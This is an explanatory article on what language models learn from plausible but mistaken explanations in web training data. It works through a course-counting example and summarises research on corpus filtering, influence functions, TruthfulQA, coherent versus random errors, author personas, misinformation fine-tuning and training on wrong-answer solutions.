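# What Language Models Learn from Plausible but Mistaken Explanations in Web Training Data

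## What is a plausible but mistaken rationale, and how do models come to train on it?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next, picks a token, and repeats. It learns these probabilities by training on a corpus, a body of text that now contains trillions of tokens, mostly from public web pages.

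On many of those pages, people explain things to one another. For example, someone asks a forum how many ways there are to fill a timetable, and a stranger replies with a number and the reasoning behind it. A *rationale* is a written explanation that a person or a model gives to support an answer. A *plausible but mistaken rationale* reads as competent but contains an error that makes its reasoning or its answer wrong. A model that trains on it might pick up the answer, the faulty method or the confident tone. It might also pick up none of these if enough correct explanations surround the bad one.

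### One problem, four explanations

A school problem shows how such errors differ. A student must choose a programme of four courses from English, Algebra, Geometry, History, Art and Latin. The programme must include English and at least one mathematics course. How many programmes are possible?

English takes one place, so the student chooses the other three courses from the remaining five. There are 10 ways to do this. Only one of these (History, Art and Latin) leaves out mathematics, so the answer is 10 − 1 = 9.

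Someone on a forum could easily reply that the student has 2 choices for the required mathematics course and can then fill the last two places from the four remaining courses in 6 ways, for a total of 2 × 6 = 12. The arithmetic is right and the order of the steps feels natural, but the method counts every programme with both mathematics courses twice. For example, it counts English, Algebra, Geometry and Art once with Algebra as the required mathematics course and once with Geometry. Three programmes contain both, so the total is three too high.

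*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) gives two more solutions to the same problem, both by Google's Gemma-2-27B model. One divides the programmes into sensible cases: both mathematics courses, Algebra without Geometry, and Geometry without Algebra. Each case contains three programmes, but the model miscounts the ways to choose two courses from three as 6, so its total is 3 + 6 + 6 = 15.

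The other solution first counts the three programmes that contain both mathematics courses. It then counts those with "Algebra and another mathematics course", which can only be Geometry, so it counts the same three programmes again. Starting from Geometry, it counts them a third time. The sum, 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, is correct, but the method counts three of the nine programmes three times each and misses the other six.

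| Version | Working | Answer | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 10 − 1 | 9 | None |
| Double-counting | 2 × 6 | 12 | Counts three programmes twice |
| Slip | 3 + 6 + 6 | 15 | Right cases, wrong arithmetic in two of them |
| Lucky | 3 + 3 + 3 | 9 | Counts three programmes three times and misses six |

Grading only final answers keeps solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning and discards solutions with better reasoning that get the wrong answer because of a small slip. Developers often grade model-written solutions this way, using a program that checks only the last line. Chandra and colleagues read ten right-answer and ten wrong-answer solutions by hand from each of two models. The reasoning was faulty in four of Gemma's ten right-answer solutions and in two of the ten from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Six of the ten wrong-answer solutions from one model and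 seven of the ten from the other had only minor problems. These samples are too small to establish a rate, but they suggest that right answers with faulty reasoning are not very rare.

A *trace*, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model writes, or trains on, before an answer. *Trace validity* depends only on the text and means that the steps correctly derive the answer. *Faithfulness* means that the steps reflect the computation that produced the answer.

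A trace can have either property without the other. Suppose a model has met the course problem so often in training that it produces 9 from memory, and then writes out the textbook subtraction. Its trace is valid and unfaithful. Suppose another model really does reach its answer by multiplying 2 by 6, and writes exactly that. Its trace is faithful and invalid. A reader with a pencil can settle whether a trace is valid. Faithfulness is harder, since it takes evidence about what happened inside the model. (By the strict standard the slip version is invalid too, because some of its lines are false, even though its plan is good.)

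### The stages of training

Models can train on rationales at several stages. *Pretraining* is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge text corpus. *Mid-training* is a later, shorter stage that continues this next-token training on text that developers have selected for quality. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with worked solutions. Fine-tuning on examples written by another model, usually a stronger one, is called *distillation*.

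The training details of most commercial models are secret. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes its data and recipes, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one complete run. Pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens and mid-training another 100 billion. A short stage then taught the models to handle long documents. Building the base model took more than 90 percent of the computation. The team kept question-and-answer sets and other task-like data out of pretraining and added them at mid-training, along with some model-written traces. It then fine-tuned its "Think" models on synthetic examples with long traces.

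The explanations in pretraining data come mainly from people, though machines now write a share of forum posts, while later training stages rely heavily on explanations written by other models. Evidence about one stage may not apply to another. An error in a forum post is a few hundred words among trillions of tokens, whereas an error in a fine-tuning set may be in one of only a few thousand examples, all chosen to shape how the model answers.

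### Why next-token training favours imitation

Pretraining, mid-training and ordinary fine-tuning all use the same measure of success. For a text made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*_T, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and *p* for the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A high probability for the actual token means a low loss. In fine-tuning the model also sees a question first, and the sum usually runs over the tokens of the solution only.

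Nothing in the formula refers to truth, and a short derivation shows what does minimise it. Fix a context, for instance the course problem followed by "the answer is". Let *q*(*v*) be the fraction of times that token *v* follows this context in the corpus, and *p*(*v*) the model's probability for it. The expected loss is

$$-\sum_v q(v)\log p(v)$$

$$=\; -\sum_v q(v)\log q(v) \;+\; \sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

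The first sum in the lower line depends only on the corpus, so changing the model does not affect it. The second sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and equals zero only when *p* and *q* agree for every token. Expected loss is therefore smallest when the model's probabilities equal the corpus frequencies.

For example, ten forum threads might pose the course problem in the same words, with seven giving the answer 12 and three giving the correct answer, 9. A model that assigns a probability of 0.7 to 12 and 0.3 to 9 would have an expected loss of 0.61 (in natural-log units). A more accurate model, which assigns 0.99 to 9 and 0.01 to 12, would have an expected loss of 3.23. Training on these threads would therefore push the more accurate model towards the wrong answer.

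This result applies to a single context. After a comment that points out the double-counting, 9 may well become the usual continuation. The same question can have different answer frequencies on a textbook page and a homework forum, and a model can learn both. Real corpora also rarely repeat a long passage word for word, so a model has to generalise from similar passages, and the derivation doesn't show how it will do that. It does show that truth can affect next-token training only through the text, for instance because correct explanations are more common than wrong ones or agree with each other better. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a program scores its answers, has a different target. Developers commonly add it at the end of training, as Ettinger's team did.

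### From forum to corpus

Most forum text in training data comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a non-profit foundation has collected since the late 2000s. Ettinger and colleagues started with 104 of its periodic dumps, which held 252.6 billion documents. They stripped out the HTML and removed spam, adult sites, pages of unsuitable length, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages in languages other than English, which left 38.8 billion documents. They then removed exact duplicates, near-duplicates, and long passages that recur across pages, in that order, which left about 9.7 billion. They sorted these by topic and by an automatic quality score, then sampled from them, repeating the pages that scored best. Web pages from Common Crawl make up 76.1 percent of the resulting mix of 5.93 trillion tokens.

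The derivation above uses frequencies after all this processing, which can differ a good deal from those on the web at large. Deduplication should reduce a mistaken explanation copied across a hundred sites to roughly one copy, but if a hundred people each make the mistake in their own words, all hundred versions will remain.

The early filters don't check whether a page is true. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) lists every rule used to cut 248.4 billion Common Crawl documents to 23.6 billion. The rules remove a page if it has fewer than 50 words or repeats too many phrases. Unless the page looks like mathematics or code, they also remove it if it has too many obscene words, too little ordinary text or too low a score for English. A tidily written forum post explaining the double-counting method passes every rule. The team also used a small classifier to label each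 remaining page for technical correctness and eleven other properties, so developers can use the correctness label to select pages.

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct count of forum text in a web corpus. The team had a large language model sort sample pages into 24 formats, trained a small classifier to copy its decisions, and ran the classifier over a cleaned Common Crawl corpus of 200 billion tokens. Comment sections and discussion forums made up 8.3 percent of the corpus, and question-and-answer forums such as Quora and Stack Exchange made up another 0.8 percent. The larger category includes comments under news stories and blog posts, many of which explain nothing, so the combined 9 percent is a high estimate for forum explanations, and it covers correct explanations as well as mistaken ones.

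Filtering by quality score can raise or lower the share, depending on the filter. The two categories together fell to 5.6 percent with FineWeb-Edu, which favours pages of educational value, but rose to 15 percent with the DCLM filter, where the question-and-answer part more than tripled. The rise is probably due to the pages chosen as examples of good text. According to Hojel and colleagues, DCLM's developers trained their classifier to recognise text like the posts on "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people answer questions in simple terms, so a page that resembles a good forum explanation scores well whether or not the explanation is right.

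Ettinger and colleagues included posts from the same Reddit forum among the good examples for their quality classifier. They sorted their pages by topic, not format, so we can only estimate how much of the Olmo 3 mix comes from forums and comment sections. If its web pages resemble those that Wettig and colleagues classified, the share is between 4 and 11 percent of all tokens, or a few hundred billion. This estimate is rough because the Olmo team also changed the balance of topics.

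Mistaken rationales also reach models by a more direct route. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow for programmers, publishes its posts as downloadable dumps. Developers often add these to a corpus separately, sometimes keeping only answers with enough votes. These additions are small next to the crawl, as Wettig and colleagues point out, but their size is a poor predictor of their influence.

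### Which documents shape a model's reasoning

The presence of forum explanations in a corpus does not prove that a model uses them when it reasons. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence from real pretraining data that it does. The researchers studied which pretraining documents had made particular answers more or less probable in two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters.

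The exact way to find out would be to delete a document, train the model again from the start and compare. At this scale nobody can afford that even once per document, let alone for millions. The team instead estimated the effect with *influence functions*, a technique from statistics:

$$I_f(x) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(x,\theta)$$

Here *x* is a training document and *f* measures how probable the model's answer is. The right-hand gradient gives the direction in which the document pushes the parameters during training, and the left-hand gradient gives the direction in which the answer becomes more probable. The matrix *H*, which describes how sharply the loss curves, converts between them. The document counts as an influence for the answer if the two directions line up, and against it if they oppose each other. *H* is far too large to compute for a model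 with billions of parameters, so the team approximated it using only some of each model's layers.

They scored 5 million document excerpts, about 2.5 billion tokens, against 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions for each model. The reasoning questions were simple. The smaller model was given two-step sums, the larger one was given linear equations, and both were asked for the slope of a line through two points. Each model could already solve at least 80 percent of questions of the kinds it was given.

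For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents in 55 percent of cases for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger. For reasoning questions, it appeared there twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. The sample did contain such documents, though. A search of part of it found intermediate results for 13 of the 20 sums, in documents outside the top 500.

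Text that shows how to do a task did rank highly. Documents with a procedure for calculating a slope, in formulas or in program code, reached the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. The questions' similar layout explains part of this overlap, and Ruis and colleagues concede that it may explain most of it for the linear equations. Layout does not seem to fully explain the overlap for slopes and sums, because control questions that looked alike but needed no calculation mostly showed no such overlap.

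Stack Exchange stood out among the sources because its documents appeared in the top portions of the rankings for reasoning about ten times as often as chance would predict. Among the 50 most influential documents, they appeared 50 times as often as chance would predict for the smaller model and 62 times as often for the larger. They were similarly over-represented at the bottom of the rankings, among the documents that made the models' answers *less* probable, and they were over-represented for the control questions too. These results show that the site's posts strongly influence the models, but they are not evidence of the posts' quality.

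The sample covered only a small part of the pretraining data, so it may have missed more influential documents. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely to change their interpretation, because the documents they found were so clearly relevant. They ignored the influence of fine-tuning data, and the tasks were easy school mathematics. Influence scores also estimate a document's effect on the probability of a text, not on its correctness. However, in a separate check on a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, removing the most influential examples and retraining reduced accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

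If models do draw mostly on procedures, some of the four versions of the course problem should be more harmful than others. The version with the slip still shows a usable method. The double-counting version shows a procedure that a model could apply to any problem containing the words "at least one", and that would give a wrong answer nearly every time. This is a conjecture, because Ruis and colleagues did not sort their influential documents by whether the procedures in them were correct.

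## When training data hold both right and wrong answers, which does a model learn?

Popular misconceptions offer a natural test, because the web contains both the mistaken beliefs and their corrections. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. A model passed a question if its answer asserted nothing false, so "No comment" counted as a pass. The best model they tested, OpenAI's GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, passed 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for a person with internet access.

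The largest models were usually the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave only "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues called such an answer an *imitative falsehood*, meaning a false answer that is probable given the training text. Larger models predict text better, so they should produce more imitative falsehoods even as they make fewer mistakes on tasks such as multiplication.

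The questions were skewed toward ones GPT-3 was likely to get wrong, though. The team tested its first questions on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write another 380. Odd phrasing alone might have caused large models to fail some of these questions, so the team also wrote questions with the same syntax but no misconception behind them. Larger models did better on these, which supports the imitation explanation.

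The trend with size has since reversed. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Lin, Chua and Evans, 2025) reports that the most capable models now often score highest, and that truthfulness seems to rise with size even in base models, which have not yet been fine-tuned into chat assistants. Base models still score well below chat models of similar general ability, so later training probably explains much of the improvement. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, September 2026) describes current models as approaching the human baseline on a newer version of the test, in which the model chooses between one true and one false answer.

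These scores are hard to interpret because the wording of the answers often reveals which one is true. Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6 percent on the old multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The two-choice version was meant to fix this, but Namjoo and colleagues still reached 68.9 percent on it, also without the questions, using only six features such as an answer's length and its number of negations. The word "nothing" appears in 61 of the 790 true answers and in none of the false ones. They have released a cleaned set of 476 pairs on which the same method does barely better than chance.

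Even a perfect version of TruthfulQA could not show whether GPT-3 repeats the most common answer in its training data or favours a certain kind of answer, because nobody knows how often each misconception and its correction appeared in that data. Telling the two apart requires a corpus in which the experimenter controls the mix of right and wrong answers.

### One right and one wrong solution to every problem

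In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) built corpora containing both right and wrong answers and trained small models on them from scratch. The main corpus has 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears with a correct worked solution and a wrong one, both in the same format.

The wrong solutions came in two kinds. A *random error* varies from case to case, so nobody could predict it from the question. For example, a solution might simplify 6*x* + 15 − 4*x* to 2*x* + 11. A *coherent error* comes from applying one false rule consistently, such as expanding *a*(*b* + *c*) as *ab* + *c*, so anyone who knows the rule can predict the wrong answer.

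The usual test of which solution a model favours compares the probability of the correct one with that of a single wrong one. This comparison is biased towards the correct solution. Suppose half the solutions in the training data are correct and the rest are split evenly among four errors. A model that merely matches these frequencies, which lowers its loss, gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.125. The correct solution is then four times as likely as any single error, even though the errors together are just as likely as the correct solution.

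Krestnikov's remedy is to add up all the wrong solutions:

$$\text{share} = \frac{c}{c + w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}$$

Here *c* is the model's probability for the whole correct solution, given the problem, and *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are its probabilities for all the wrong solutions that the error-generating program could have produced. In the example, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 4 × 0.125), or one half. Frequency matching alone therefore can't explain a share above 50 percent.

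The choice of measure changes the result a great deal:

| Model size (parameters) | Random errors: correct solution beats one wrong solution | Random errors: share of correct solution | Coherent errors: share of correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

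By the pairwise measure, every model strongly favours correct solutions over random errors. By the share, only the largest does, and by nine points.

A small model can have a low share without favouring errors, because it gives some probability to wrong solutions it never saw, and these add to the denominator. When Krestnikov trained models on a related corpus with no errors at all, the share was 99.7 percent at 86 million parameters but only 64.1 percent at 3.5 million. A drop of that size could mask a modest preference for correct solutions. On a second corpus, which did not pair a right and a wrong solution to each problem, the preference was already present at 12 million parameters (57.6 percent) and rose to 59.4 percent at 86 million.

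The correct solution had no advantage over coherent errors at any size. The shares were slightly below 50 percent because the wrong solutions were a little shorter on average, and shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities. When the two solutions were the same length, the shares were between 46.7 and 49.3 percent.

Changing the mixture brings out the contrast. With four different random errors for every correct solution, frequency matching would give the correct solution 20 percent, and the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36.1 percent. Coherent errors got no such discount. When they made up 60 percent of the solutions, the smallest model favoured the wrong solution in 72 percent of pairs, and when they made up 80 percent it did so in 90 percent. (The pairwise comparison is fair here, since a coherent error has only one form.)

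### Why predictable errors survive

Krestnikov started with compression, because a model that predicts text well can also encode it in fewer bits. A few correct rules cover thousands of correct solutions, but a model has to memorise random errors one at a time, so a model with limited capacity might learn the rules and neglect the errors. A coherent false rule is about as compact as the true one, so the model should still learn it. By the same reasoning, the model should learn a longer, more complicated false rule less well than a short one, and two experiments tested this.

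The first experiment replaced the single false rule with several and drew one at random for each problem. Going from one rule to two raised the pairwise score from 47 to 79 percent, while the share barely changed, from 47.9 to 47.8 percent. An earlier version of the paper presented this rise in the pairwise score as its main evidence for compression. With ten rules, the pairwise score reached 90 percent and the share fell to 38.7 percent. The only change was the number of forms among which the model had to split its probability.

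The second experiment used one false multiplication rule, which added an offset from a table to the correct product. Longer tables made the rule longer without changing the rest of the problem. As the table grew from 1 entry to 64, the correct solution's share seemed to rise from 55.6 to 71.8 percent at 86 million parameters when compared with the wrong solution in the corpus. Compared with all the wrong solutions the table could produce, its share fell from 55.6 to 51.3 percent. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that the advantage of correct answers grows with the length of the false rule, and now treats compression only as a motivation for the work.

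A third experiment points to predictability instead. It used larger models, from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and tested them on problems outside the training set. Every wrong solution again added an offset to a product, and the versions of the corpus differed in how they chose the offset:

- When the choice was random, the correct solution's share was between 54.5 and 56.8 percent.
- When the last digit of one number in the problem determined the offset, a pattern the models could learn, the share was between 43.1 and 44.7 percent.
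- When the offset depended on the sum of all the numbers in the problem, the models failed to learn the pattern, and the share was between 53.2 and 56.1 percent, about the same as for random errors.

In the last case the errors followed a strict rule, but the models treated them much like noise. What a model learns seems to depend on whether it can predict the errors, whatever their source.

The shares below 50 percent might mean that the model has moved towards the false answers, or only that it is less confident in the correct one. When Krestnikov compared the correct solution with just the wrong solution the pattern picked out, the correct one still had a share of 65.1 percent at 474 million parameters. The corpora also contained different problems, so one set may have been easier to learn from. A model of similar size with an older architecture showed hardly any preference for correct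 solutions over random errors (51.2 percent), so the advantage may depend on the architecture.

The multiplication rule with a single table entry is an exception. It adds the same offset every time, so it is a coherent error with one possible form, yet the correct solution had an advantage at every model size, from 62.6 percent in the smallest to 55.6 percent in the largest. The rule spoils only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the working correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for why this result differs. Models can therefore favor the correct solution over a coherent error, and it is unclear which property determines when they do.

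### What this means for the course problem

The double-counting solution to the course problem is a coherent error because it always gives 12, and it gives equally predictable wrong answers to similar questions about committees or menus. If the experimental results apply here, a model trained on equal numbers of examples of this method and the correct one would learn both about equally well, and it would favour the wrong method if that were more common.

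The miscount behind the answer 15 looks more like a random slip. But 6, the wrong count of ways to choose two courses from three, is the number of *ordered* pairs, so a student who always counts each order separately will always get 6. Whether an error is random or coherent depends on how many people make it in the same way. Among misunderstandings, a model is therefore most likely to learn those that are widely shared.

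In real text, unlike in most of these corpora, people check one another. For example, anyone who lists the possible programmes will find nine. Krestnikov built a version of the coherent-error corpus whose tasks included checks that depended on other areas of mathematics. In pairwise comparisons, the correct solution then won 70.9 percent of the time in the smallest model, up from 47.2, and 60.5 percent in the largest, up from 51.4. This is only a hint that corrections and cross-checks in the surrounding text help a model reject a consistent mistake, because Krestnikov did not measure the share for these models.

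The experiments are weak evidence of how large any of these effects would be in a commercial model. The largest model tested had about 3 billion parameters, the corpora contained only formal mathematics, and Krestnikov makes no claims about deployed systems. An attempt to repeat the work with Wikipedia paragraphs succeeded only in part. Models did not favour the original text over a version that consistently swapped names, such as Japan for France, but the random swaps had too many possible forms to have a cumulative effect.

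### Learning who is speaking

In Krestnikov's main corpus, right and wrong solutions begin with the same words, so the opening gives a model no clue about which will follow. Web pages contain many such clues, since a health agency and a conspiracy site, for example, differ in tone, vocabulary and the other claims they make. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that models use these clues to infer what kind of author is writing. In their account, authors who tend to be truthful resemble one another, so the model groups them into a *persona*. It can then continue a text as that kind of author would, even on a subject none of them covered in its training data.

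In their first test, they looked for signs of a persona before the model answered. They gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, and trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. The probe could predict from the activations for the question alone whether the coming answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (which combines two kinds of accuracy) of about 65 percent. It did no better than guessing when given only the activations for the instruction that preceded every question. The signal is modest, because the probe was right at most about 70 percent of the time, while always guessing "untruthful" would have been right about 60 percent of the time.

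In a second experiment, the team fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to 80 percent of the questions and tested it on the rest. The questions covered unrelated facts, so memorising the training answers should not have helped. Truthful answers rose from 39 to 74 percent. Fine-tuning on false answers cut them to 10 percent. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia did not increase truthfulness, which suggests that practice at answering questions did not cause the rise.

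Another possible explanation is that the model learned to deny things. Joshi and colleagues note that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, and Namjoo's team later measured the extent of such patterns. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54 to 59 percent, well within the margin of error, while untruthful fine-tuning clearly lowered it, to 31 percent. The results are therefore fairly good evidence that a model can generalise a habit of giving popular false answers, but weaker evidence that it can generalise a habit of telling the truth.

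The most informative test used invented arithmetic, and the team controlled how each author used it. Each operator had two readings, such as addition and subtraction, and the team picked one at random to be "true". Every equation began with its author's label. In one version of the data, some authors used the true reading of nearly every operator, while others used the false reading of nearly every one. In another, each author used the true reading for some operators and the false reading for others, with little overlap between authors in which operators they treated truthfully.

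The team then added new authors whose equations covered only three of the four operators, and asked the model to continue an equation with the fourth. In the version with consistent authors, the model gave the true reading for a new author who had been truthful so far and the false reading for one who had not. In the version without consistent authors, it tended to give the false reading even for the most truthful author. Probes could recover both the true and the false answer from the model's activations, whoever the author was. The model seems to have computed both answers and then selected one based on the author.

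Since the team chose the "true" readings at random, the result did not depend on truth. The model learned which authors agree with one another. Truthful authors on the web have a reason to agree because they describe the same world, but people who share a misconception also agree. The setting was also simpler than real text because the author labels were explicit and both answers were equally easy to compute.

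The persona account and Krestnikov's results are compatible because they describe different conditions. A model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones when the context reveals the author; otherwise, which answers it learns depends on their frequency and predictability. Plausible but mistaken rationales are a hard case for the persona account because they read as competent, so their style gives little sign that they are wrong.

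### What is true and what sounds true

If a model builds up a general representation of truth, we might expect it to grow steadily during pretraining. Wen, Wu and colleagues tested this on real pretraining runs in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026). They used checkpoints (saved copies) from two open model families, Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Apertus with 8 and 70 billion.

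Their test puts truth and plausibility in conflict. The prompt first gives labelled examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The model then has to label 287 true claims that sound false, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, and 277 common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles. A model that has learned from the examples to judge claims by whether they sound true will get both kinds wrong.

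During training, models switched suddenly back and forth between labelling by truth and labelling by plausibility, even after trillions of tokens. Wen and colleagues found the same behaviour in several other tests in which a shallow pattern competes with the real task. In one test, the prompt contained sums whose answers ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum that broke the sequence. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model scored 81 percent after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0 percent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion.

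Wen and colleagues ruled out several ordinary explanations. Scores on standard benchmarks stayed stable over the same checkpoints, so the models were not getting worse and better at everything. The jumps also appeared in the underlying probabilities, a single further training step changed almost nothing, and averaging five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. The team suspects that general and shallow mechanisms compete for limited space in the network, and that the most recent training data determines which wins. In a small trial with the number-sequence test, they could steer the model either way by choosing its next training data, but they did not try this with the test of truth.

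A model that fails the truth test may still have learned the fact, because "is true" and "sounds true" both fit the examples in the prompt perfectly, and the model may have followed the second. The results do show that, in models of a realistic size trained on real web text, pretraining does not reliably make truth the default pattern. Larger models followed the deeper pattern more often across the tests, but they still switched. All these checkpoints came from before mid-training and fine-tuning, so the results don't measure how often a finished assistant makes the same mistake. The team also did not trace any switch to mistaken explanations in the data.

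### From a false answer to a bad decision

So far, "learning" an error has meant giving the wrong answer more probability. That may not reliably predict what a model does with the error later. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, continued training eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on text containing 1,000 false statements about each of several capitals, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They trained control models on the same text with the true capitals.

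The trained models then played a guessing game that never appeared in training. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is among four named cities, and a fixed rule picks the city that best fits its answers. Because the rule is fixed, the choice can change only if the model's answers change.

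In direct comparisons between the two capitals, the models assigned the false one a higher probability 95.8 to 100 percent of the time. In the game, their answers led to the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the controls' answers. Part of the gap comes from the rule, which can tolerate one wrong answer in seven. But the smallest model also followed the falsehood inconsistently on single questions. On questions that distinguished the two capitals, it favoured the answer that fit the false one 42 percent of the time, compared with 27 to 29 percent for truthfully trained models.

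Overall accuracy in the game fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, it fell from 88.1 to 61.7 percent while choices of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points, so the false capital does not account for most of the drop. Mixed answers, some consistent with Paris and some with Berlin, can point to a third city. After training on fewer false statements, some models still favoured the true capital when asked directly but made more wrong choices about the same countries in the game.

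Later training on the true statements corrected the models' answers more easily than their decisions. In one study, where the false statements had replaced the true ones, corrected models again favoured the true capital in at least 96.4 percent of direct comparisons, but their accuracy in the game was 10.8 percent, below the 12.5 percent expected from chance. Models that had never seen the falsehoods scored 88.4 percent after the same correction. Where the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, corrected models still scored 82.7 percent. The second case is closer to the web, where a mistake and its correction usually both remain, so the below-chance accuracy in the first is probably not typical. The correction studies also covered few runs, and a thousand repetitions of a bare falsehood is a large number.

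In a second experiment, Tian and Rizoiu used real misinformation that offers an explanation of events. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people faced some form of legal action, and police had charged 24 of them with allegedly lighting fires on purpose. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages from such posts, mixed into other text, and asked it for summaries and briefings about the fires. Of the model's 36 answers, 15 included arson arrests as fact, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183.

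To find out which part of the posts caused this, they wrote new passages that varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that used the phrase "arrests for arson" led to the false claim in 58 percent of answers, even when they gave the correct number, 24. Passages that gave the wrong number but described the charges correctly never led to it. The test covered only one claim and one model, with three training runs per condition, but it suggests that a model can repeat a false account of what happened without the figure that came with it. A check for the figure 183 would have missed eight of the 15 false answers. Similarly, deleting every page that gives 12 as the answer to the course problem would leave the double-counting method on pages about committees and menus, where it produces other numbers.

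## Does training on wrong worked solutions make a model reason worse?

Several research groups have fine-tuned models on worked solutions that end in the wrong answer, and most of these models became better at solving problems than they were before fine-tuning. Developers usually fine-tune only on solutions whose final answer matches the answer key. A worked solution gives a model more to imitate than the answer alone, because it also shows how to split a problem into parts, carry a calculation through and check the result. A solution can do most of this well and still end in the wrong number.

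Almost all of this evidence comes from fine-tuning models that were already pretrained, and the wrong solutions came mainly from other models. The tests also measure only whether final answers are correct, so "better at reasoning" here means more right answers on problems that seem to require reasoning.

### Training on the discarded traces

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, took 3,000 mathematics problems and had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, write 16 traces for each. A program compared the final answers with the key, which split the 48,000 traces into 22,222 with right answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. The team fine-tuned four models on each set separately and tested them on five collections of mathematics problems. With the standard loss, the average scores were:

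| Model | Before fine-tuning | After right-answer traces | After wrong-answer traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% |

Across these runs and a second series with a modified loss, models trained on wrong answers reached 97.7 percent of the accuracy of models trained on right answers, and 94.7 percent of the improvement. The Llama model had the lowest share of the improvement in the table, at 79 percent, but reached 95 percent with the modified loss. The pattern also held when the team trained on science questions, when a Gemma model wrote the traces, and when Qwen3-4B wrote much longer ones. On tests of general knowledge, science and programming, the two kinds of training differed by about one point on average.

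However, most traces for an easy problem went into the right-answer set, and most traces for a hard problem went into the wrong-answer set. If hard problems make better training material, this imbalance would hide some of the harm from the errors. The wrong-answer set was also 16 percent larger.

Yu and colleagues then tested training with few right-answer traces. Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 20.4 percent after training on 512 of them. Adding five wrong-answer traces for each right-answer one raised the score to 26.4 percent, and the benefit shrank as the number of right-answer traces grew. The model went through each set 15 times, so the larger set, with six times as many traces, also gave it about six times as much training. The result shows that adding wrong-answer traces can be better than adding none, but not that they are as good as extra right-answer traces.

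In an experiment with web-browsing agents, successful conversations were better training data than an equal number of mixed successes and failures, but adding failures to the successes still improved the score. In *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), a model trained on 2,030 successful conversations scored 39.3 percent, and a model trained on the same number drawn at random from successes and failures scored 36.5 percent. Training on the whole pool of 3,682, including the failures, gave 41.6 percent.

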